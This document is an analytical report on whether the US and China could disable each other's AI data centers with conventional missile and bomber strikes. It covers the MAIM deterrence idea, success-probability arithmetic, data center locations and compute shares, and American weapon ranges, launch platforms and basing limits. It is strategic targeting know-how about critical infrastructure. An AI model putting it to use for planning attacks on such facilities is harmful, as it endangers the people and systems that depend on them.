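# Military feasibility of conventional strikes on AI data centers inside the United States and China

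## The question and the steps a strike must complete

AI data centers are the buildings in which companies train and run artificial intelligence. The United States and China are both building large ones far inside their borders, and since 2025 strategists have been asking whether either country could disable the other's with conventional strikes, meaning non-nuclear attacks that physically damage their targets. Could American missiles or bombers hit data centers in the Chinese interior, and could Chinese missiles or bombers hit data centers in the American Midwest or South? How many could each side hit, and how long would those sites stay out of action? This report covers hacking only as an alternative.

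The question took its present form in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They named this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. They argued that no great power would wait for a rival to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival could dominate everyone if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The means they list escalate from spying to covert sabotage by hackers and insiders, open cyberattacks on cooling and power, physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. They say they are describing how deterrence may work, not recommending attacks.

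The abstract of "Superintelligence Strategy" refers to the "relative ease" of sabotaging a dangerous project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The paper relies mainly on hacking and calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary". Its strictly military argument is a single clause, which says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. It argues that burying the data center would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in. Its discussion of deterrence does not estimate how many missiles a strike would take, whether either country has them within range, or how soon the target would be running again.

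That may be enough for deterrence, since a threat can work without being certain to succeed. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want each state to expect that its rivals will disable a project they fear, and if the hackers fail, that expectation has to rest on something else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), one of the replies, warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, a dangerously unstable position. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented Jacob Stokes's report for the think tank CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), as a call to consider such strikes. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers the same year made the subject much less hypothetical.

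### What an AI data center consists of

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometers apart. A "site" is therefore often a campus, and a strike on it may require hitting several buildings with more than one bomb. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas, for example, covers about 3.5 square kilometers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

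An AI data center holds its chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in cabinets called racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The rest of the building has to be designed around that density. Electricity comes from the grid, a power plant built for the site, or both, with diesel generators as backup. The plans for one Anthropic site list 238 of these generators. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and carries off the heat, and large chillers release that heat outdoors. The site can't operate without working chips, power and cooling. An attacker can therefore try to destroy the compute, meaning the chips and the machines built around them, or only idle it by cutting off power or cooling.

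The industry measures data center size in megawatts. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while a large AI center can exceed 100. In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the capacity for the computing hardware alone. One gigawatt is about what a million American homes use. The sites average roughly 160 megawatts each and range from under 50 megawatts to 1,246 at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee. These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its figure for a site falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The same ranking projects that a planned Microsoft campus will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

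The analysis below assumes that the attacker knows where the sites are. This favors the attacker only slightly, because the chillers are big and must stand outdoors, where Epoch AI can identify them in commercial satellite images. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. The analysis does not assume that the attacker knows what each site is used for. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using the compute at a site it has measured in detail, and operators can split one site among many users and jobs. An intelligence service should do better, but how much better is unknown.

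### The weapons

A cruise missile is essentially a small pilotless jet. It flies within the atmosphere the whole way, often low, and the common subsonic kind takes hours to fly a long route. A ballistic missile gets its speed from a rocket at the start, then coasts on an arc towards its target. A hypersonic glide weapon also starts on a rocket, but then glides and maneuvers in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, or about a mile every second.

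A hypersonic glider can change course after it leaves the rocket, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) identifies as its distinguishing feature. The name is misleading because the warheads of long-range ballistic missiles fly just as fast and would reach the target at least as soon. The defender would probably see the launch but could not predict the glider's path, and so would have trouble guessing the target and steering interceptors towards the weapon. The glider would arrive in minutes, whereas an aircraft or a subsonic cruise missile would take hours. The Pentagon is also pursuing hypersonic *cruise* missiles, which use an air-breathing engine called a scramjet, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify which type they mean.

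Conventional strikes also require more accuracy than nuclear ones, because a nuclear warhead can miss by more and still destroy its target. Russia has put a nuclear warhead on its long-range glider, but the United States is not known to be developing nuclear-armed gliders. The Congressional Research Service notes that American gliders may therefore need to be more accurate than Russian ones and will be harder to build.

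A standoff weapon is a cruise missile, ballistic missile or glider released from far enough away that the launching aircraft, ship or vehicle stays outside most defenses. A penetrating aircraft, usually a stealthy one, flies into defended airspace and releases its weapons close to the target. One-way attack drones are cheaper, uncrewed aircraft that destroy themselves on what they hit.

### Reach, penetration, damage, repetition

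A strike with any weapon must complete the same steps in the same order. First, the launching aircraft, ship or vehicle has to get within range, and the weapon has to work and cover the distance. The weapon then has to get past the defender's integrated air and missile defense, a system of radars, interceptor missiles, fighters and command posts that work together. The leakage rate is the share of attacking weapons that gets through this defense. Next, the weapon has to do enough damage to stop the site from operating for as long as the attacker needs. If the attacker wants the effect to last, it also has to strike again, because the defender will repair what it can, move surviving chips elsewhere and open new sites.

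A strike must complete every step to succeed, so the chances of completing each step multiply. In an invented example, a weapon has a 90 percent chance of reaching the edge of the defenses, a 50 percent chance of getting through them if it reaches them, and an 80 percent chance of idling the site if it gets through. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so it fails nearly two times out of three even though no single step has worse than even odds.

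The obvious remedy is to send more. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently, *n* weapons leave the site running with a chance of 0.64 to the power *n*. Here is what that does for an attacker who wants thirty sites:

| Weapons per site | Total weapons | Chance of idling a given site | Expected sites idled, of 30 | Chance of idling all 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 36% | 11 | practically zero |
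| 4 | 120 | 83% | 25 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 270 | 98% | 29 | 58% |

Four weapons per site are plenty if the attacker needs to succeed at only most of the thirty sites. Succeeding at all thirty takes more than eight per site, and even then the odds are only slightly better than even. Much of the disagreement about whether strikes are "feasible" comes from writers assuming different goals for the attacker.

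Independence is the weak point of this arithmetic. Suppose one bomber carries all four weapons for a site. Either it gets within range or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, all four are lost together. The chance of idling the site drops from 83 to about 78 percent, and no number of extra missiles in the bomb bay can lift it above 90. The same goes for a mistake about how the defenses work or where the chips are: it spoils the whole salvo at once. Real failures tend to come in such clumps, which makes a plan that looks safe on paper less safe than the table suggests. (Clumping can also help the attacker. If a defender's radar network fails, everything leaks.)

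The example also shows how much it would matter if hypersonic missiles were impossible to intercept, as claimed. The leakage rate would rise from 50 to 100 percent, doubling a single weapon's chance of success to 72 percent. Three weapons per site, ninety in all, would then give about even odds of idling all thirty sites. That is a big improvement, but it affects only one step, and it helps only a country that has ninety such missiles with enough range and is willing to use them on data centers.

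### Three levels of ambition

"Could they do it?" has no single answer, because the attacker might be after quite different things.

The least demanding aim is to hit one site once. This is closest to the physical strike in the MAIM proposal, which is meant to stop a particular project that a rival finds intolerable. Such a strike makes sense if the project is at a single site, which it may be. Epoch AI argued that data centers were growing fast enough for companies to keep each big training run at one site for about two more years, though it called it far from clear that they would. One strike does much less to reduce a whole country's compute. Colossus 2, the largest site anywhere, accounts for about 8 percent of the IT power that Epoch tracks, and the five largest sites together account for about 28 percent. A single strike in China may remove even less. According to Epoch AI's *AI data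 centers*, one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The next level is to hit several dozen sites in a single wave. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then covered, most of them American, held 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so such a wave could remove a large part of a country's capacity but would leave a good deal at sites that are smaller or harder to find. It would also differ politically from a smaller attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample escalation ladder places a large-scale attack on many data centers on the rung for broader hostilities, above the rung for attacks on data centers or their power plants. The description of strikes on data centers as a single option short of war therefore fits only the lower rung.

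The most demanding aim is to keep new capacity from coming online, which requires a campaign of strikes. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, and a single wave would only delay the rival, for a period that depends on how quickly it can rebuild. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total facility power, and a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Those figures are for commercial construction in peacetime. A government at war might build faster by ignoring permits and budgets, or much slower if it could not get the chips. The targets are also growing, as the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

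In the invented example, if the defender repairs or opens ten sites every six months, at nine weapons per site the attacker needs 180 weapons a year for as long as the rivalry lasts, on top of the 270 for the opening wave. The percentages would also have to be as high in the third year as on the first night. They might improve if the early strikes destroyed the defender's radars and interceptor batteries, but destroying those would take weapons not counted in the 270.

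## Where the data centers are in China and the United States

Where China and the United States have put their chips determines how many sites a real attacker would have to hit (the example above assumed thirty) and how far inland its weapons would have to fly. China's government has a national plan for where data centers go, while companies in the United States have mostly built wherever they could get electricity soonest.

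### China's "East Data, West Computing" program

Most Chinese AI companies are in the east of the country, while the west has more spare land, wind and sun. In 2020 Chinese officials conceived a plan to address this mismatch, and they formalized it in 2021, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). China Daily reports that the program, called "East Data, West Computing", started in early 2022.

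Despite its name, the plan covers building in the east as well as the west. It designates eight regions as computing hubs, where data center construction is supposed to concentrate. Strider and SCSP class four of them as eastern because local demand is heavy: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing, even though the last is about 1,000 kilometers from the sea. The western hubs are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Within the hubs, the government has marked out ten clusters where the data centers are to be built. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* points out that several clusters are close to big cities, while those in Inner Mongolia are more remote.

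The distances below are straight lines on a map, rounded, from the parts of each hub where construction is concentrated.

| Hub | Nearest coast (km) | Nearest open sea (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greater Bay Area | 0–250 | 0–250 |
| Yangtze River Delta | 0–300 | 0–300 |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 0–300 | 300–600 |
| Guizhou | 600 | 600 |
| Inner Mongolia | 450–550 | 750–850 |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | 900–1,100 | 900–1,100 |
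| Gansu | 950 | 1,050 |
| Ningxia | 1,100 | 1,300 |

The two columns differ in the north because the nearest water there is the Bohai, an almost enclosed gulf that American ships would be very unlikely to enter during a war. The open sea begins at the Yellow Sea, a few hundred kilometers farther out. An attacker would need even more range than the right-hand column shows, because it would want to keep its ships and aircraft well away from the coast.

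### How much of China's compute is inland

Chinese officials publish a figure for "intelligent computing", meaning capacity suited to AI, measured in EFLOPS (quintillions of calculations per second). China had 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, and 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (Mi, 2026). *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026), published in August, cites the National Data Administration as saying that the eight hubs hold more than 80 percent of the national total.

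That doesn't put 80 percent in the west, since the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. To get the western share you have to add up local figures, and these are patchy:

- Inner Mongolia had 326 EFLOPS at the end of July, or 13 percent of the national total at the time.
- Guizhou passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, more than nine-tenths of it for AI, and is aiming for 190 in 2026, according to China Daily (2026).
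- Gansu's cluster passed 100 EFLOPS in 2025, and the provincial government expects more than 150 in 2026, according to Hu and Ma (2026), in *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*.

If Guizhou and Gansu both meet their targets, the three regions would have 666 EFLOPS, about a quarter of the September total. Ningxia's capacity is unknown, but if it equals Gansu's, the four western hubs would hold a little under a third of that total. The other four hubs would then hold about half of China's AI capacity, and three of them are on or near the coast.

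This estimate is shaky. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province next to Shanghai, had 65.5 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025, which the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) presents as a leading position. Gansu's cluster already had more than that. If 65 EFLOPS is a lot for a coastal province, it is hard to see how the coast could have close to half of the national total, so the national and provincial figures may not cover the same chips. The national figures also grow unevenly. Officials reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June and 2,450 for the end of July, a 12 percent rise in one month, then growth of only 6 percent over the next two months, probably because different agencies count differently.

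Epoch AI's figures don't depend on official declarations, so they offer a partial check on them. Epoch AI measures a site's performance in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. Chinese officials count calculations at 16-bit precision, and an H100 does about a quadrillion of those per second, so one EFLOPS is roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. China's official total is therefore about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 for one campus in Inner Mongolia, and its *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 for another. Together they account for about three-fifths of the official figure for the whole region, so that figure at least looks possible.

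Nobody outside China seems to know how much of the country's frontier compute, meaning large blocks of good chips that could train a leading model, is in the west. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) placed most of the advanced sites in big cities and described many western ones as general-purpose. That may have changed since. The operator of the larger Inner Mongolian campus says the site is used to train large language models, and Epoch AI expects the campus's capacity to triple by the third quarter of 2027. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the AI company DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt data center in the same region. The western share of frontier compute is probably rising, but even the estimate that the west has a quarter to a third of compute of all kinds is a guess.

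The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

### Cheap power or protection from attack?

China may have moved its computing inland to keep it safe from American missiles. Mao's government did something similar in the Third Front campaign, which began in 1964, when it built factories deep in the interior because it feared a war. The campaign used some of the same provinces.

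The evidence suggests, though, that cheap power is the reason for the present program. Strider and SCSP say it aims to balance computing between east and west and to use the west's clean energy. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says in a translator's note that land and electricity are relatively cheap in western China. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that in Inner Mongolia, green electricity costs about five US cents per kilowatt-hour, the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months of the year, and signals reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds. More than 60 percent of the region's computing capacity already goes to Beijing.

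Official planning documents mention security, but the security passage in a government compute plan that CSET translated covers networks, applications and supply chains and doesn't mention bombs. A government worried mainly about attack from the sea would also probably not have put three of its eight hubs on or near the coast. The program began three years before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM.

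The best-known opposing claim comes from *Data Centers at Risk*, published by the Philadelphia think tank FPRI. It says that China plans more than 300 new data centers with both commercial and defense functions and treats computing as national defense infrastructure, but offers little support for this. Even if the claim is right, a data center's military use doesn't show that anyone chose its location for protection.

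Someone in Beijing may still have noticed the military benefit and seen no reason to publicize it. The motive does not change how far a missile has to fly, but it does affect what else an attacker should expect to find. A government that wanted protection, rather than just cheap electricity, would probably also bury some sites or move air defenses towards them.

### Where American compute is

Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Northern Virginia, the traditional center of the data center industry, is just over 200 kilometers from the Atlantic. The newest and biggest campuses are further inland. The five largest, each with at least 636 megawatts of IT power, are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Northern Georgia is under 400 kilometers from the sea, western Tennessee and the interior of Texas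 roughly 550, central Ohio nearly 700, and northern Indiana about 1,000. Iowa and Nebraska are around 1,300 kilometers from the sea, as far inland as Ningxia.

American companies chose data center sites for fast access to power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center and finds that a one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million over its lifetime, while doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice as much for power to get it a year sooner, which favors places like Texas over places like California. The model of the American case does not include protection from attack. The Midwest sites are hard to reach from the sea because companies built where they found grid connections, gas and land.

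Some security writers want the government to take location into account. FPRI recommends spreading data centers across regions so that one disaster, hack or grid failure can't paralyze the country. It cites an Amazon outage in northern Virginia in October 2025 that disrupted banking and logistics. This argument concerns ordinary cloud computing, but it also applies to AI.

Epoch AI's published totals allow a rough estimate of how many sites hold most of the compute. Between 11 and 34 sites hold half of the 15.7 gigawatts it tracks. The five largest have 4.4 gigawatts, so reaching half takes another 3.4 gigawatts. No other site is bigger than 636 megawatts, so at least six more are needed. The remaining 94 sites average 120 megawatts, so at most 29 more are needed if they are added from largest to smallest.

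Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites held 46 percent of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. If all the tracked sites were American, and power were a fair proxy for compute, 18 to 71 sites would hold half of *all* American AI compute. Uncertainty about coverage widens that range further, but the total would still be dozens of sites rather than hundreds.

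### How the two countries compare

The United States has somewhere between five and ten times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025. Tao cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, and a RAND estimate that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

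Smuggling causes much of the uncertainty about China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Using the low and high smuggling estimates instead gives a total of 1.6 to 2.9 million. The five American sites with the most compute together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice China's official capacity in September 2026.

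It would be easy to conclude that American compute is concentrated and Chinese compute is spread out. In absolute terms the American sites are certainly bigger. As shares of each country's own total, the difference mostly disappears. On the assumptions above, the five largest American sites hold somewhat under a fifth of American compute, or nearly 4 percent each. The two Inner Mongolian campuses hold about 8 percent of China's official total, or 4 percent each. (There may be larger Chinese sites that Epoch AI hasn't found, in which case China is the more concentrated of the two.)

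Chinese sites also get less compute per megawatt because they mostly use less efficient domestic chips. The two campuses provide around 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 provides nearly 1,200. An attacker who ranked targets by power use or cooling equipment size would overestimate the compute at Chinese sites. Eliminating a given amount of compute would mean destroying more than twice as much building space in China as in the United States.

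Distance from the coast does little to distinguish the two countries' data center locations. Guizhou is about as far from the sea as western Tennessee, and Gansu about as far as northern Indiana, although China has more hubs near the shore. The bigger difference is that the United States has allies and bases close to China, while China has nothing similar close to the United States.

### What makes a target list shorter or longer

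The more concentrated a country's compute is, the fewer sites an attacker has to hit. If 20 campuses hold half of it, destroying that half takes 20 successful strikes, however many smaller data centers the country has. China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), but an attacker interested in frontier AI could ignore most of them. The 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips are a better guide to the number of targets. Gigawatt campuses may reduce that number further. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the state-owned operator China Mobile is building data parks on that scale.

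Concentration also helps the defender, which can mass its air defenses around a few regions. Some of the compute will not be on anyone's list, because owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to publicize where the chips are.

Spreading a training run over several sites increases the number of sites an attacker would have to hit. In the simplest method, each site trains on different data and the sites regularly exchange their changes to the model. Over long distances, these exchanges can leave expensive chips idle, so companies have preferred a single campus. If they can keep the delays short, the run becomes much harder to stop. If an attacker destroyed one of five equal sites, the other four could resume from the last saved copy of the model at 80 percent of the original speed, and the remaining work would take 25 percent longer. If all the chips were on one campus, destroying it would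 stop the run until the company found others.

In December 2025 China switched on an experimental network that links 40 cities across about 2,000 kilometers, with a claimed 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl sells data center services, and the efficiency figure doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network. China is further along in a more modest kind of dispersal, assigning separate jobs to different sites. By March 2026 a national platform for monitoring and assigning computing work had connected about 72 percent of the country's AI capacity, CGTN (2026) reported. That could help the government move jobs away from a damaged site even if no single job can run across all the connected sites.

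Inference, or running a finished model for its users, is much easier to spread across sites than training, because each request can go to whichever site is free. Mi reports a forecast that inference will make up 85 percent of China's AI computing by 2030. An attacker may need to hit only a fairly small number of sites to stop the next model from being trained, but would need to hit nearly every site to stop China from using the models it already has.

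Companies can use chips located in other countries, as the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Chinese companies can connect remotely to data centers in Malaysia or elsewhere, and strikes on China would leave that compute running. Bombing Malaysia to get at it would be a drastic escalation. Pressing the host government or the operator to cut off the Chinese customers would be a much better option for the United States.

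Building data centers abroad can put American compute within easier reach of the country's enemies. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* recounts that Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and later threatened a $30 billion Stargate site there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf then rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. The United States has around three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute at home, so it could lose all its compute in the Gulf and still be far ahead of China.

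## American weapons that can reach China's interior

The United States could strike a data center in Guizhou or Inner Mongolia with missiles fired from submarines, ships, trucks or aircraft, or with bombs dropped by stealth bombers. It has all of these weapons, though some only in tiny numbers. How far inland each weapon can reach depends on its range and on how close to China its launcher can get.

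### The reach arithmetic

A missile fired from the sea can reach inland as far as its range minus the launcher's distance from the coast. A missile with a range of 1,600 kilometers, fired from a ship 1,000 kilometers offshore, can reach 600 kilometers inland.

The table gives the farthest point from which each missile could reach each of two hypothetical data centers, one 500 kilometers from the sea and the other 1,500. The first is slightly closer to the sea than Guizhou, and the second is somewhat farther from it than Ningxia, the most remote of the computing hubs. JASSM is the Air Force's main long-range cruise missile, Tomahawk is the Navy's, and Dark Eagle is the Army's hypersonic glide weapon, which has two published ranges.

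| Missile | Range (km) | Launch point for a target 500 km inland | Launch point for a target 1,500 km inland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JASSM, original version | 370 | 130 km inside China | 1,130 km inside China |
| JASSM-ER | 930 | 430 km offshore | 570 km inside China |
| Tomahawk | 1,600 | 1,100 km offshore | 100 km offshore |
| Dark Eagle, lower figure | 2,780 | 2,280 km offshore | 1,280 km offshore |
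| Dark Eagle, higher figure | 3,500 | 3,000 km offshore | 2,000 km offshore |

The original JASSM's range is too short for either target. The extended-range JASSM-ER is impractical against the farther one because the aircraft would have to fly 570 kilometers into China before firing, and a standoff weapon is meant to avoid that. The Tomahawk could in theory reach both targets from 100 kilometers off the Chinese coast, but a surface ship would be unlikely to survive that close in a war, and a submarine would be taking a big risk. The remaining options are Dark Eagle, its naval counterpart, and aircraft that fly into Chinese airspace.

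Parts of China are much more than 1,500 kilometers from the sea. The point on Earth farthest from any ocean is in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, about 2,600 kilometers from the nearest coast. A Tomahawk fired from that coast would fall 1,000 kilometers short. Xinjiang is closer to Central Asia than to the Pacific, but the United States has no bases in Central Asia.

The formula also overstates the reach of cruise missiles, which don't fly in straight lines. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) describes the missile as flying an evasive route at very low altitude, and every detour uses up part of its 1,600-kilometer range.

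### Cruise missiles from bombers

JASSM, the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, is a stealthy subsonic cruise missile with a 1,000-pound-class warhead designed to penetrate hard surfaces. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)* (2022) gives a range of more than 200 nautical miles for the original version and more than 500 for the extended-range JASSM-ER. The table uses these minimums, 370 and 930 kilometers, so the true ranges may be higher. JASSM-ER's demonstrated reliability was 93 percent. The Air Force had received 3,609 JASSMs of all kinds by the end of 2022.

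Older bombers would carry most of the weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026) counts 76 B-52s and 44 B-1Bs. Neither is stealthy, but that matters less if they can fire from outside the range of air defenses. A B-1B can carry about two dozen JASSMs, so twelve B-1Bs could deliver the 270 weapons in the hypothetical thirty-site example if all the sites were within range.

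Most of China's inland data center hubs would be out of range of a JASSM-ER launched from international airspace. The Pentagon lists such attacks among the missile's intended uses, for cases where political constraints rule out entering a country's airspace. International airspace begins about 22 kilometers offshore, and a missile launched from there reaches roughly 900 kilometers inland, far enough to hit Guizhou and Inner Mongolia but not Gansu or Ningxia. That launch point would put a large, visible bomber at the very edge of Chinese airspace. If the bomber stays 500 kilometers offshore, the missile reaches only 430 kilometers inland, which leaves every western hub out of range.

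A longer-range JASSM may be coming. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-158 Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)* lists an "XR" version with a range of about 1,000 miles, which would match the Tomahawk, and equates it with the AGM-158D, a model due for delivery from 2027. However, the Pentagon's report describes the AGM-158D as a JASSM-ER with a data link for updating the target in flight. According to Shephard's *Dubai Airshow 2025* (2025), the XR is a prototype funded by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, with flight tests planned by the end of 2026. It seems safest to assume that the Air Force likes the plan for a 1,000-mile JASSM but does not yet have the missile.

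### Tomahawks from submarines and ships

The Tomahawk also carries a 1,000-pound-class warhead, and submarines are the best place to fire it from. They can get closer to the coast than any surface ship, they don't need tankers, and no ally has to agree to the launch. A Tomahawk fired from a submarine 600 kilometers offshore could hit targets 1,000 kilometers inland. In theory, that range covers Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and part of Chengdu-Chongqing. To hit Ningxia, the submarine would have to come within about 300 kilometers of the coast.

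The Navy is retiring the submarines best suited to these strikes. Each of its four converted Ohio-class submarines can carry up to 154 Tomahawks, according to CNN's *The US Navys plan for almost 20 guided missile subs*. One of them, USS Georgia, began the inactivation process in the summer of 2026, and the other three are due to follow over the next several years. The Navy has already delayed some of these retirements. Fabey's *SSGNs spared fiscal year 2026 decommissionings* reported that USS Ohio and USS Florida had apparently avoided being decommissioned that year. The three remaining submarines can carry up to 462 missiles in total, though they would rarely all be at sea at once.

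Lengthened Virginia-class submarines will replace the three Ohios. TWZ's *Stretched Virginia Class Recategorized As Guided Missile Submarines* puts their capacity at 40 Tomahawks each, compared with 12 in the vertical tubes of existing Virginias. The Navy would need twelve of the new boats to match the Ohios' capacity. The U.S. Navy's *Navy to Reclassify Virginia Payload Module-equipped SSNs to SSGNs* (2026) announces nineteen, with the first arriving in fiscal 2029 and the last in fiscal 2038. Unless the Navy delays the Ohios' retirement again, it will have fewer Tomahawks on submarines in the early 2030s than it has now.

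American surface ships, which are far more numerous, also fire Tomahawks. However, they have to stay farther from China's coast, and their launch cells also have to hold the missiles that protect the ship. Once their missiles are spent, both ships and submarines must go somewhere safe to reload.

### Launchers on allied islands

Typhon is the Army's trailer-mounted launcher for firing Tomahawks from land. Each launcher has four cells and each battery has four launchers, so a battery can fire 16 missiles before it reloads. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026) describes two activated batteries and plans for three more by fiscal 2028. All five together would have 80 missiles ready to fire, about half the load of one Ohio-class submarine.

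The Army sent its first Typhon to the Philippines in April 2024 and has kept it there. In May 2026 it fired a Tomahawk from the launcher during a drill there (Chavez 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*). The military will store another Typhon indefinitely at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa, according to a Japan Times report cited in *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher* (DeCamp 2026).

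Typhon, with a range of 1,600 kilometers, can't reach Guizhou from Okinawa or the northern Philippines. The straight-line distance is about 2,100 kilometers from Okinawa and 1,700 from northern Luzon. Both sites are roughly 650 kilometers from the nearest point on the Chinese mainland, which leaves 950 kilometers of range. Guizhou is well under 950 kilometers inland, but the coast nearest to it is farther from the launchers. From either site, Typhon threatens the hubs around Shanghai and Guangzhou but none of the four western ones. A submarine can move to the stretch of coast nearest its target before firing, while a launcher on an island can fire only from that island.

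Typhon also faces political obstacles. An early edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Strategic Mid-Range Fires (SMRF) System* (Feickert) reported only that basing discussions with several countries in the region "were ongoing". The Army has since found two hosts, the Philippines and Japan, and *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm* (Gomez, 2026) reported that more launchers were going to the Philippines. American officials say they coordinated every aspect of the Philippine deployment with Manila, including the launchers' location. In Japan, the mayor of Kadena, the town that hosts the air base, called the deployment "totally unacceptable", and the town lodged a formal complaint. China had objected to a Typhon in Japan a year earlier (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*).

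A country that allows the United States to store launchers on its territory may also refuse to let it fire them at China. Under a 1960 exchange of notes, Washington is supposed to consult Tokyo before it starts combat operations from bases in Japan. Japan would readily agree if China had attacked it. It might refuse a preventive strike on a data center, because it would be helping to start a war over an AI system and would be closer to the retaliation than the United States. The Philippines would have the same worry. American planners should probably count on Typhon only in a war that has already begun for some other reason.

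### Hypersonic weapons

Dark Eagle, officially the Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, is the only American missile that can strike 1,500 kilometers inland when launched far from China's coast. The Army fires it from trucks. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) cites a reported range of 1,725 miles, or 2,780 kilometers. Janes, the defense publisher, gives a range of up to 3,500 kilometers.

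The difference determines whether the missile could reach China from Guam, the American island in the western Pacific, which is about 2,900 kilometers from the nearest mainland coast. 19FortyFive's *The Era of Dark Eagle* asserts that Dark Eagle could hit mainland China from there. With a range of 2,780 kilometers, it would fall just short of the coast, while with 3,500 it would reach about 600 kilometers inland. The higher figure seems more accurate, because in a June 2024 test the missile reportedly flew more than 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometers) from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands. Even with the longer range, it could reach only the nearer part of the interior from Guam. To hit a target 1,500 kilometers inland, the Army would have to put the launcher within 2,000 kilometers of the coast, which in practice mostly means on the territory of an ally, which would again have to consent.

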